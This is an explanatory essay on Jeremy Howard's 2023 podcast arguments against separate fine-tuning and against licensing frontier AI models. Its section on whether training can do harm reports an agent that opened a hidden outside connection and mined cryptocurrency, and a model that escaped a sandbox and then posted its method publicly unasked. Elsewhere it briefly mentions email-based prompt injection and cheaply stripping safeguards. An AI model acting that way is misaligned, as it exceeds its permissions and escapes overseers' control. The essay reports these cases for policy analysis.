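# Jeremy Howard on Latent Space, "The End of Finetuning" (2023): his case against fine-tuning and against AI licensing

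## The episode, the essay and Howard's aim of making AI accessible

Jeremy Howard is an Australian data scientist who co-founded fast.ai, a small self-funded group that teaches people to build AI systems and writes free software for them. In October 2023 he was the guest on *The End of Finetuning*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who work with AI. He said that the usual way of training language models, which he had helped to invent, was wrong. He ended by asking listeners not to let a trusted few keep powerful AI to themselves. Three months earlier, his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) had made that case at length, arguing against making developers get a government licence before they train advanced models.

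### Weights and training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, even if the training data and code stay private. (In 2023 Howard mostly said "open source", which strictly requires more than that.) Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and offer access through a service. In 2023, for example, people could use OpenAI's model GPT-4 through ChatGPT, but they could not download its weights.

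Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Fine-tuning comes afterwards. In an unfinished memoir, *What on earth is going on with AI?*, Howard describes it as briefly continuing the training on a small amount of data, so that abilities the model already has become usable for a particular task. The task can be narrow, such as telling whether a film review is favourable, or broad, such as answering questions helpfully. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a further step of this kind. People compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and training then pushes the model towards answers of that sort.

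### Why Howard chose transfer learning

Howard took a philosophy degree at the University of Melbourne, though by his own account he barely earned it. He worked 80 to 100 hours a week at the consultancy McKinsey from the age of 19 and skipped every lecture in his second and third years. He was interested in ethics and cognitive science, above all the question of whether a machine that only manipulates symbols could ever understand anything. He decided that it could, but that nobody was likely to build one complex enough.

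He then founded and sold two companies, the email provider FastMail and an insurance-pricing business. He told the podcast that he was proud of neither, and that the insurance work may have left the world slightly worse off. He next became president and chief scientist of Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from data, and was its top-ranked competitor in 2010 and 2011. There he saw neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, begin to win contests. He then started Enlitic, which applied them to medical diagnosis. He said he found that medicine was more than he could fix on his own, so he began to think about equipping large numbers of people who already knew their own fields.

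That became fast.ai, which he started in 2016 with his wife Rachel Thomas, who has a doctorate in mathematics. They funded it themselves and turned down grants and commercial work. On the podcast Howard recalled that almost everyone then thought deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) required a doctorate and a place in one of about five laboratories. He and Thomas asked what was keeping outsiders out. The people who got good results relied on tricks they had never published, there was little software or data, and newcomers had no easy way to get enough computing power.

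Transfer learning reduces the data and computing needed to train a model. It starts with a network that somebody else has trained on a huge set of photographs, and that has already learned to pick out edges, corners and lettering. A plant scientist who wants to spot diseased leaves, for example, can train that network a little further on a much smaller set of leaf pictures. fast.ai taught this in its first lesson, at a time when, Howard said, other courses hardly mentioned it. He later applied the idea to text in ULMFiT, the three-step recipe that he disowned on the podcast.

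Howard has since moved his work to a company, Answer.AI, which he announced on 12 December 2023 in *A new old kind of R&D lab* (Howard, 2023). The entrepreneur Eric Ries co-founded it with him, and the venture firm Decibel invested 10 million dollars. Alessio Fanelli, one of the podcast's two hosts, is a partner at Decibel. When Howard returned to the show in 2024 for Latent Space's *AI Magic*, Fanelli dated their first emails about working together to mid-November 2023, almost four weeks after the original episode came out, which lessens the apparent conflict of interest. Howard's aim of making AI accessible seems to have survived the move. A returning co-founder of fast.ai wrote in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026) that the group "had grown into Answer.AI" and was still trying to put powerful technology in more people's hands. In June 2026 Howard was still calling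 for AI research to be opened up, in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted.

### The DAWNBench contest

On the podcast, Howard's main example of a small team competing successfully with a much larger rival is DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest that closed in April 2018. Entrants had to train a program to recognise images to a fixed accuracy, and Stanford ranked them on how quickly and cheaply they reached it. The best-known task used ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, and required 93% accuracy.

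As Howard tells it, friends at Google told him that the company had assembled a big team to win with its own special chips, called TPUs. He feared everyone would conclude that only Google could do deep learning well. With ten days left, he and Thomas gathered a group of students, tried every trick they had, and "ended up winning".

The published results are less kind. These are the ImageNet entries that matter, from the tables kept by Stanford DAWN, the research project behind the contest:

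| Date | Entrant | Hardware | Time to 93% | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google | Half a "pod" of TPUs | 30 min 43 s | none given |
| April 2018 | fast.ai and students | 1 rented machine, 8 graphics chips | 2 h 57 min | $72.40 |
| April 2018 | Google | 1 Cloud TPU | 7 h 29 min | $49.30 |
| September 2018 | fast.ai with a US defence unit | 16 rented machines, 128 graphics chips | 18 min 6 s | $118.07 |
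| December 2018 | Huawei | 128 graphics chips | 9 min 22 s | none given |

Google won the April round on ImageNet on both speed and listed cost, as Petrik (2018) also reports in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*. fast.ai won the contest's smaller task, CIFAR-10, which uses tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. Its team trained a CIFAR-10 model in 2 minutes 54 seconds and, in a separate run, trained one for 26 cents.

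In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, Howard (2018) was more careful, claiming the fastest ImageNet run only among entries on a single machine, on graphics chips, or on hardware the public could rent. He also claimed the lowest actual cost. His team had rented spare capacity at about a third of the normal price, while Stanford's rules counted the full price. A third of $72.40 is about $24, well under Google's cheapest entry, so that claim looks fair.

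Howard beat Google's time four months later, in a second effort with Andrew Shaw, a member of the April team, and Yaroslav Bulatov of the Defense Department's innovation unit. He describes it in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018). On the podcast he seems to have confused the two efforts. He lists training on non-square images among the tricks of the ten-day sprint, but he wrote in his post that August that the idea came up after the contest had finished.

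The tricks were real advances. The April team started training on images 128 pixels across and moved up to 288 by the end. A network doesn't need much detail to learn roughly what a cat looks like, and it processes small images far faster. Using whole rectangular photographs, instead of cropping them to squares as most people did, cut the time needed to reach the target by another 23%.

The result is good evidence that in 2018 a few capable outsiders could do first-rate work on rented machines for the price of a dinner. It is much weaker evidence for Howard's claim in the August post that it had never been true that "big results need big compute". The August team used 128 processors, as many as Google had. The contest also fixed the accuracy in advance, so nobody had to build anything better than what already existed, and by the end of the year Huawei had halved the time again. Five years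 later, in the Dislightenment essay, Howard guessed that GPT-4 had cost around 100 million dollars to train, which no student group could afford.

### What the episode covers

Fanelli hosted the episode with Swyx, the founder of Smol AI, and Latent Space released it on 19 October 2023. The audio lasts 69 minutes, but the published transcript's timestamps run to 84, so most passages come earlier in the recording than their timestamps indicate. The transcript is machine-made and gets some names wrong. For example, Chris Lattner, who designed the programming language Swift, appears once as "CrystalLiner". Swyx chose the title, and he admitted in 2024 that he had "editorialized" it and that Howard was slightly uncomfortable with it.

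By the transcript's timestamps, the first 22 minutes cover Howard's background and the origins of ULMFiT. The next 13 minutes or so cover fast.ai, including DAWNBench, and about 13 more cover what goes wrong when people fine-tune language models. The conversation then turns to Discord, the chat service where much of the open-source work on language models was happening, mostly in private channels. Howard advised people who wanted to join those channels to message a moderator, show some work and then do the small jobs they were given, since almost nobody does. They spend about eight minutes on Mojo, a new programming language from Lattner's company that Howard hoped would make fast AI code easier to write. They then discuss small models, what a beginner should learn and a few quick questions.

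Very little of this is about policy. Early on, Howard says it seemed wasteful and "kind of dangerous" to leave deep learning to a handful of people with doctorates. Just before the 27-minute mark, in a remark lasting about twenty seconds, he says he and Thomas started fast.ai because they saw a dystopian future coming if "a small group of elites" controlled the world's most powerful technology. He adds that this still looks likely, though perhaps a little less so thanks to their work.

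At 1:21, Fanelli asks for one message that listeners should remember. Howard says people can worry about what bad people would do with a powerful new technology and try to keep it from everyone, or they can expect that a great many people would use it to make life better. He thinks societies have had this same argument over writing, the printing press and education, and he sides with wide access every time. If only a trusted elite may run AI, he says, "all bets are off" about where society ends up. Fanelli agrees, and the episode ends without anyone arguing the other side.

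Howard doesn't mention a bill, a regulator or a licensing scheme in either passage. Any more specific argument he makes against licensing comes from the essay.

### Where the essay came from

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while Howard was on holiday on an island off Queensland. He had expected something like it for years, but it still unsettled him. When he got home he rang Ries, then spent two months asking 54 people from AI, economics, policy and other fields what was going on and what anyone should do about it. Nearly all of them said they had no idea.

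Around the same time, Markus Anderljung and his co-authors were writing "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models and raised the possibility of licences. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI agreed to let Howard review it and gave him drafts before publication. He called this a red-team review, after the computer security practice of having one team attack another's system to find its weaknesses. The European Parliament then passed its version of the EU's AI Act, with sweeping new rules on building large models, and Howard expanded his review into an essay on regulating model development in general.

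By then he had discussed the issues with more than 70 experts. Ries worked closely with him throughout. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, helped him strengthen his criticism of it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among those who commented on the text. These discussions make it less likely that Howard misread the proposal he was attacking, though they don't mean that the people he consulted agreed with him.

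Howard wrote the essay before the podcast. It is dated 10 July 2023 and describes how good open models were "as of July 2023", although its web address contains 2023-11-07.

### What joins the two arguments

Access to model weights matters to both Howard's advice about training and his politics. On the podcast he describes taking a trained model and teaching it to write SQL, the language people use to query databases, in 15 minutes on a single graphics chip. This is what he always wanted transfer learning to make possible, but it only works for someone who has a trained model to start from.

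In the essay, Howard points out that in July 2023 no major commercial model came with its weights, and companies offered fine-tuning only for older, weaker models. OpenAI planned to offer some for GPT-4, but Howard expected this to be of limited help. When a company runs the fine-tuning on its own machines, it decides which models customers may adjust and how much. Its own staff can study the weights directly, change them and use what they learn to build the next model sooner. Howard thinks the gap between the company and its customers would keep widening, and that licensing would make it permanent.

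The continued pre-training that Howard wants to replace fine-tuning with also involves changing an existing model's weights, and for longer, so it depends on access to them at least as much. This makes it less odd than it may seem that he rests so much on fine-tuning and then says on the podcast that there is no such thing.

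## Howard's claim that separate fine-tuning is the wrong way to train

Howard first showed ULMFiT, the fine-tuning method he later rejected, in a fast.ai lesson in late 2016. Sebastian Ruder, a doctoral student in Ireland, saw the lesson and offered to turn it into a paper, which he and Howard published as *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018).

At the time, researchers who wanted a program to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable mostly trained it from scratch on labelled reviews. Howard reasoned that a model couldn't finish a Wikipedia sentence about who signed a law in 2016 without learning something about presidents, laws and dates. Transfer learning might then apply that knowledge to other tasks. His friends in the field told him it definitely wouldn't work.

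### The three steps of ULMFiT

Step one, pre-training, trains the model to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles containing 103 million words. (On the podcast Howard says he used the whole of Wikipedia, which fits his 2016 trial better than the published version.) Step two continues this training on text from the target field, such as film reviews, which doesn't need labels. Step three adds two small layers that classify the text, and trains the model on labelled reviews.

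The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities because its new training data leave out the kinds of data it learned from before. Howard and Ruder saw signs of it when they ran step three the usual way, training every layer at once. On IMDb, a standard collection of film reviews, the error rate was lowest after one pass through the data and then rose.

Their solution was to limit how far training could move the weights. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Lower layers of a network tend to hold general features and upper layers more specialised ones, so they set each layer's learning rate to that of the layer above divided by 2.6. The rates climbed quickly over the first tenth of training and then declined slowly. In step three they also used gradual unfreezing, training only the top layer for one pass, then the top two, and so on down.

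Gradual unfreezing did little by itself, cutting the error rate on held-out IMDb reviews from 6.87% to 6.37%. Adding the quick climb and slow decline in the learning rate brought it down to 5.04%, and adding the layer-by-layer rates brought it to 5.00%.

On the IMDb test, the full method got 4.6% of reviews wrong, against 5.9% for the best earlier system. With 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it did as well as training from scratch on 100 times as many labels. Howard and Ruder slightly overstate their results in the summary, which claims error cuts of 18–24% on the majority of six datasets. Their detailed results show cuts that large on only three. Errors fell by 4.8% and 2.0% on two others, and the sixth had too few test questions to tell whether the method helped.

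Skipping step two raised the error rate on the held-back IMDb reviews from 5.00% to 6.99%. Since step two is just more text prediction on more relevant text, this result provides some support for what Howard recommended five years later.

### From film reviews to ChatGPT

Howard told Latent Space that ChatGPT's training still follows his three steps, though what happens in them has changed. The second step is now instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, and the third is RLHF.

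*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. For the RLHF step, contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings. OpenAI then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the second model to score its answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

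Howard gives this change of contents as his reason for changing his mind. He designed step three to make a model narrower. A model that only sorts film reviews can lose its ability to handle French without harm, but a general assistant has to keep everything it has learned.

His history of the years in between is less reliable. On the podcast he says that after OpenAI's first GPT "everybody hated fine tuning" and the field went backwards for years. In *What on earth is going on with AI?* he writes that GPT and Google's BERT were so impressive that their makers didn't bother with fine-tuning. In fact they fine-tuned both. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it had pre-trained the first GPT and then fine-tuned it, and that the work extended ULMFiT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added a single output layer to their model and fine-tuned it for each task.

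The turn away from fine-tuning that Howard remembers came with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers credited pre-training followed by fine-tuning with substantial gains. But they replaced the fine-tuning with a few worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot learning. OpenAI returned to fine-tuning within two years with InstructGPT.

Howard also recalls Alec Radford of OpenAI telling a New York Times reporter that he hadn't tried pre-training on a large general collection of text until he read the ULMFiT paper. OpenAI's 2018 announcement gives ULMFiT a smaller role, alongside the company's own earlier work and a paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le. Ruder's essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* likewise treats ULMFiT, GPT and a third system, ELMo, as parts of one shift towards pre-training whole models. So the field seems to have adopted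 Howard's idea faster than he remembers, though he shares the credit for it.

### Learning from a single example

Howard's doubts about separate fine-tuning grew out of a Kaggle contest in 2023. He and a friend, Jonathan Whitaker, were fine-tuning a language model to answer hard multiple-choice science questions, and its loss behaved strangely. Loss measures how wrong a model is. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes produce the highest loss.

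Loss normally falls smoothly. Theirs fell in steps, with a sudden drop at the start of each new pass through the questions. Howard had seen this before, and it had always been a bug. He blamed the training software, but other developers told him they saw the same steps with different software and different data, and some of them were training all of a model's weights. Whitaker reproduced the effect in a companion piece, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*

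The other developers' explanation was that the model had memorised each question after seeing it once. Howard found this hard to believe, since neural networks usually need many passes to learn any one example. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) accepted the developers' explanation after two experiments.

In the first, they made two passes with the questions in the same order. In each pass the learning rate rose over the first tenth and then fell. If the model was memorising, it should have best remembered the questions it trained on while the rate was high, and the curves fit that. In the second pass the loss didn't fall at first, then dropped sharply towards the end of the first tenth, on questions the model had first seen at a high rate. Near the end of the pass, on questions first seen at a low rate, the training loss rose, which neither man could remember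 seeing before at a sensible learning rate.

In the second experiment, the learning rate rose and fell once over three passes through the training data, with settings that made learning slower. Loss on new questions got worse only in the third pass, when the model became very confident, but its accuracy on them kept improving.

On the podcast, Howard says they predicted the results ahead of time. In the post, they mostly show the curves and then explain them, which is weaker evidence than a prediction, and they ask readers for other explanations. Still, it is hard to explain without memorisation why the loss gets worse on the questions the model had been trained on at a low learning rate.

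The model learned something from its first pass through the data, but it needed a second to come close to knowing the answers. Howard told the podcast that a drop of 0.3 in the loss meant "basically it knows the answer". A drop of that size multiplies the probability of the right answer by *e*^0.3, or about 1.35. In their first run the loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after one pass, so the probability of a typical right answer rose from about 45% to 61%. (Guessing among five choices would give 20%.) After the second pass the loss was under 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of more than 82%.

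Howard and Whitaker think it happens because a large pre-trained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so a small change to the weights can have a large effect. If they are right, forgetting becomes a bigger problem. After a model has trained on ten examples of a common pattern, one exception might override them instead of counting a tenth as much. Rewording the training examples, a common way to discourage memorising, may also help less, since the model could learn much the same information from either wording. One remedy they suggest is to use a rich mixture of data throughout training to keep the model from forgetting.

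### Continued pre-training and Code Llama

By the podcast a month later, that suggestion had become Howard's main recommendation. He says "there's no such thing" as fine-tuning, only continued pre-training. In his view, developers should from the start include every kind of data that matters, such as instructions, exercises, code and ordinary documents. As training goes on, the data should get better and closer to the model's intended tasks. Developers can remove low-quality text, but they should keep reasonably large amounts of every kind of data.

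His main cautionary example is Code Llama, which Meta made by training its general model, Llama 2, on another 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them code. Howard says that he and others had hoped at least 50% of the data would be other text, but that only about 0.3% was, so the model became good at code and bad at everything else.

That figure is far too low. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) lists 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% general text.

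| Source of the figure | Non-code share | Non-code tokens in a 500-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Howard on the podcast | 0.3% | 1.5 billion |
| Howard and Whitaker, a month earlier | 10% | 50 billion |
| Rozière and colleagues | 15% | 75 billion |
| Howard's preferred minimum | 50% | 250 billion |

Much of the text about code contains snippets of code, so a strict count of general text would include only the 7%, or 35 billion tokens. Howard spoke of 0.3% of the "epochs", or passes through the data, so he may have been thinking of another column in Meta's table, which shows that the run covered only about 1% of Meta's huge collection of general text.

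Meta fell well short of what Howard wanted on either count, but its researchers were aware of the problem. Rozière and colleagues kept the general text to help the model retain its understanding of ordinary language, and early trials suggested that this also improved one coding score. When they later trained a version to follow instructions, they mixed in some of the old code and text for the same reason.

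Howard gives no test scores for what Code Llama lost, and he and Whitaker wrote only that "perhaps" a mix nearer half and half would have prevented the loss. The corrected figure also complicates his advice. If the model forgot a great deal with 15% other text in the mix, then keeping every kind of data isn't enough, and a developer needs to know how much of each to keep. Howard acknowledged this near the end of the episode, when he named the right mix of data as one of the open questions he most wanted somebody to study.

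### GPT-4 and the alignment tax

Howard's other example is RLHF, which he says also "breaks models". He says Microsoft's work with an earlier, less aligned version of GPT-4 showed that this version was better than the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI's exam results don't show any such damage. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averages 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, with scores rising on some exams and falling on others. The model also did much better after RLHF on TruthfulQA, which measures how well models avoid repeating popular misconceptions. But multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model writes essays or programs, so Howard could be right about work of that kind. Even then, RLHF might not be the cause. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent about six months after pre-training on making GPT-4 safer and easier to use,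 so an early version could differ from the released one in many ways.

GPT-4's calibration clearly did suffer. When a well-calibrated model puts a 70% probability on its answers, it is right about 70% of the time. GPT-4 was close to this after pre-training but much further off after OpenAI's further training. Howard, oddly, is inclined to excuse this. He and Whitaker wrote that it's fine for a model to be over-confident because people generally care about accuracy, but over-confidence surely matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

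Forgetting may not be the cause, either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) relies on OpenAI's result for the basic finding, but attributes much of the problem to scoring. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better if it guesses. If scoring is the main cause, mixing in old data wouldn't fix the problem, because guessing would still raise the model's score.

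Howard's explanation fits InstructGPT much better. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning ability lost in making a model helpful and safe. Alternating the RLHF updates with ordinary text prediction on pre-training data greatly reduced these declines, and people liked the answers just as much.

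That is good evidence that forgetting caused much of the tax and that a remedy like Howard's works. OpenAI had published part of the remedy 19 months before he said on the podcast that people were seeing alignment taxes because they were training models wrong.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval

By 2023 many developers preferred to leave a model's weights unchanged and use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Howard accepts that RAG is useful, but calls it an "inefficient hack" and thinks fine-tuning deserves at least as much effort.

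Howard gives the example of searching a collection of research papers to answer a question about all the ways to make models run more efficiently. The search will find a review article that lists them, if one exists, but not the separate papers that each describe one method, because none of them resembles the question. Fine-tuning on the whole collection would put the information into the weights, and a developer could then add retrieval on top.

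Swyx pointed out that many people doubted whether fine-tuning could teach a model new facts. Howard thought it obviously could, because the model had learned its existing facts in pre-training and fine-tuning is the same process. It is the same process, but pre-training may present a fact in hundreds of wordings, while a small set of company documents may state it once. Howard's own experiment gives reason for caution, because the model in the two-pass run got no better at new questions while it was memorising its training questions. Retrieval also has practical advantages that he doesn't discuss. Somebody can correct a document and change the next answer, and the user can check the passage the answer came from.

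### What became normal practice

When Howard returned to Latent Space in 2024, Swyx suggested that continued pre-training was now happening. Howard agreed, and put his position more mildly than before. He said it "wasn't the end of fine tuning", and that the stages were just less separate than he and Ruder had suggested. He thought developers should carry more of the original data into the later stages, and could run those stages for much longer, as Meta had done with Llama 3.

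Swyx mentioned that Snowflake had trained its Arctic model in three phases, with progressively less web text and more code. "They're getting there", Howard replied. He wanted the mixture to change slightly with every batch, just as he preferred a learning rate that changes smoothly to one that jumps. He conceded that the difference wasn't huge. It may not matter much at all, and an analogy with learning rates isn't enough to tell whether it does.

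Much of what Howard asked for is now routine under the name of mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of data. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its data and code, has such a stage. The model still predicts text, but a much larger share of that text is mathematics, code and worked questions. This is close to Howard's idea that the data should become better and more specific as training proceeds.

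Developers of leading models haven't adopted the single continuous run. Olmo 3, like other leading models, still goes through separate stages of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining. One good reason is that reinforcement learning needs a model that can already produce answers worth rating, so it can't begin at the start of training. It may also cause less forgetting than training on human-written examples, because the model learns from its own answers, which are closer to what it would have produced anyway. However, the losses in InstructGPT show that this protection is far from complete.

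Narrow fine-tuning is still in use too, largely because of low-rank adapters. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains nearly 17 million numbers, while a typical adapter for it consists of two strips, each 16 numbers wide, with about 131,000 numbers in total. Training less than 1% as many numbers makes fine-tuning cheap, including for people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

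Howard and Whitaker used an adapter in their Kaggle experiments. Howard's company Answer.AI later released a version called QDoRA, which the podcast's hosts described as matching full training even for continued pre-training. An adapter can still make a model worse at other things while attached, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it restores the old abilities.

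## The case for licensing frontier models and Howard's case against it

The proposal Howard attacked is more cautious than his account of it suggests. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) covered only frontier models, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include letting a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They didn't think any model in use in July 2023 had reached that level, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might.

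### Why they wanted rules before release

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall skill at predicting text improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users discover other abilities after release. They found, for example, that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step.

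Released models are also hard to make safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can even hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out private data.

Models also spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them online. Anderljung and colleagues thought policing how hospitals, power companies and other identifiable users apply AI wouldn't be enough, because criminals and hostile governments don't answer to a regulator.

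"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that experts from industry, universities and civil society develop safety standards, and that frontier developers be required to register and report what they were building. A regulator could publicly name and fine companies that broke the rules. The strictest option was to require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to train one, since models can be stolen before release and companies use them internally first. The paper described licensing as justified only for the riskiest work, where other measures looked inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of the day.

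What a developer could do with a finished model would depend on the results of its risk assessment:

| Result | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person does | Release it, keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for perhaps a year |
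| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines and could also predict which germs would escape them | Offer it with identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring |
| Severe risks that nobody can reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture | Keep it back, and consider deleting it |

Anderljung and colleagues judged danger by what others call marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. By this standard, a model isn't dangerous just because it repeats instructions for a weapon that are already easy to find.

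### Howard's argument

The essay moves back and forth between history, economics and security, but Howard's main argument has five steps:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm.
2. A rule that demands safe models therefore forces developers to keep the weights and let the public in only through a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
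3. People who can study and alter the full model can do far more than the customers of the service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they could become more powerful than any state.
4. Everyone who wants money or power then goes after the full model. Some steal it through bribery or blackmail, some spend 100 million dollars or so to train their own, and others work their way into the companies and government departments that control it.
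5. The public, including the scientists who might have found defences, has nothing comparable to protect itself with. Howard thinks history shows that only violence undoes such large differences in power, and that with AI on the other side even violence might fail.

Howard says his argument depends on AI becoming enormously powerful. If progress levels off, he thinks the rules would at worst be unnecessary and give some companies a comfortable market, which "would be a shame, but we can live with it". In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, published in AI Frontiers, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner singles him out as someone outside the AI safety community who takes the potential power of advanced AI seriously.

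The first two steps assume a stricter rule than the one Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Their proposal didn't require a guarantee of harmlessness, and a developer whose model passed its assessment could still publish the weights. But the assessment had to account for whatever people might add to the model later. An enormously powerful model would be unlikely to pass, so step two is probably right in the case Howard cares about.

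He also writes that he hasn't seen the problem of unequal access "mentioned or addressed anywhere". The published white paper warns that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their new authority and that industry could capture the regulator. Howard worked from drafts, which may have lacked this passage. The paper's proposed remedies are powers to counter market dominance, and public support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI. Neither would give the public access to the most powerful models, so his objection still applies.

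### His alternatives

Howard would regulate what people do with AI. A company that puts a model into a medical device would have to meet the rules for medical devices, and anyone who used a model to commit a crime would be liable for it. Developers would have to disclose how they built their models and what data they used, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose that, and some connections would need a safety audit first. He also wants society to protect the infrastructure, for example by securing machines that print DNA, and to support open models so that independent experts can look for threats with the best tools.

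He still held this position in April 2024. In a passage that Willison quoted, he added that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

Much of this is compatible with the white paper, which also recommends that companies selling DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. The disagreement is over whether such measures would be enough. Liability deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, but it does little to stop a terrorist or a foreign government, and a court can't compensate anyone for a pandemic. Howard replies that AI could help find the weak points, since "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it". However, defenders also have to fix each weakness everywhere, and an attacker can exploit any place they miss.

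### Whether training a model can do harm

Howard sharply distinguishes developing a model from using it. He argues that a model takes in numbers and calculates other numbers, so it can do nothing until somebody connects it to a system that acts. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He adds in a footnote that developers should still think about ethics, but says they needn't ensure safety at that stage.

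This was a reasonable description of pre-training in 2023. It doesn't describe how companies now train agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. Agents learn by doing such tasks on real computers, so they are already acting during training.

At the end of 2025, a team at Alibaba published a technical report on an agent called ROME. During training, the agent had opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's servers to an outside computer and diverted graphics chips to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and the team found out from firewall alerts. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a tester had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being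 asked.

The two incidents show that a model can cause trouble before its developer releases it, though neither did much damage and the second began with an instruction to escape. Howard could answer that running an agent inside a company is a use, and that his rules would cover it. That would preserve his principle, but a regulator would then need to know what companies were running internally, before any customer saw it. Much of the reporting that Anderljung and colleagues proposed was meant to provide this information.

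### Training by volunteers

Howard argues that governments can't enforce limits on the computing used for training, because people all over the world can link their computers online. Gamers own the same kind of chips that AI companies use, and volunteers have pooled their computers in projects such as Folding@Home, which simulates proteins. He concludes that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer in the world could enforce the kind of safety the white paper proposes.

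Volunteers who train a model together are limited by the connections between their machines. Chips in a data centre exchange results after every small training step. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculated that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years. Volunteers avoid this problem by letting each machine work alone for many steps and then share a compressed version of what it has learned.

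Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used this method in *Covenant-72B* (2026) for what they describe as the largest run of its kind. Each participant took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed its update more than 146-fold. Anyone could join without approval, because a program tested whether each update improved the model's predictions and rejected poor updates. But participants were expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips each. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run that is closer to what Howard had in mind. It used 330 contributed machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics chips.

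Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives the following comparison of the runs. Marin is an open project that isn't decentralised, and its model uses only 23 billion of its weights for any one token. The figure for Grok 4, a leading commercial model of 2025, is implied by Epoch AI's comparison.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
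| Pluralis-8B, from the *Agora* run | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 20,000 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as many |
| Marin | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 200 times as many |
| Grok 4 | not public | not public | 5 × 10^26 | – |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for the largest Llama 2, and did slightly worse on several other tests. Meta released Llama 2 in the same month as Howard's essay, so by this measure the biggest decentralised effort was nearly three years behind a model that anyone could already download. Marin got much further, but it used computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife (Open Athena, 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*), and a regulator could easily find a project like that.

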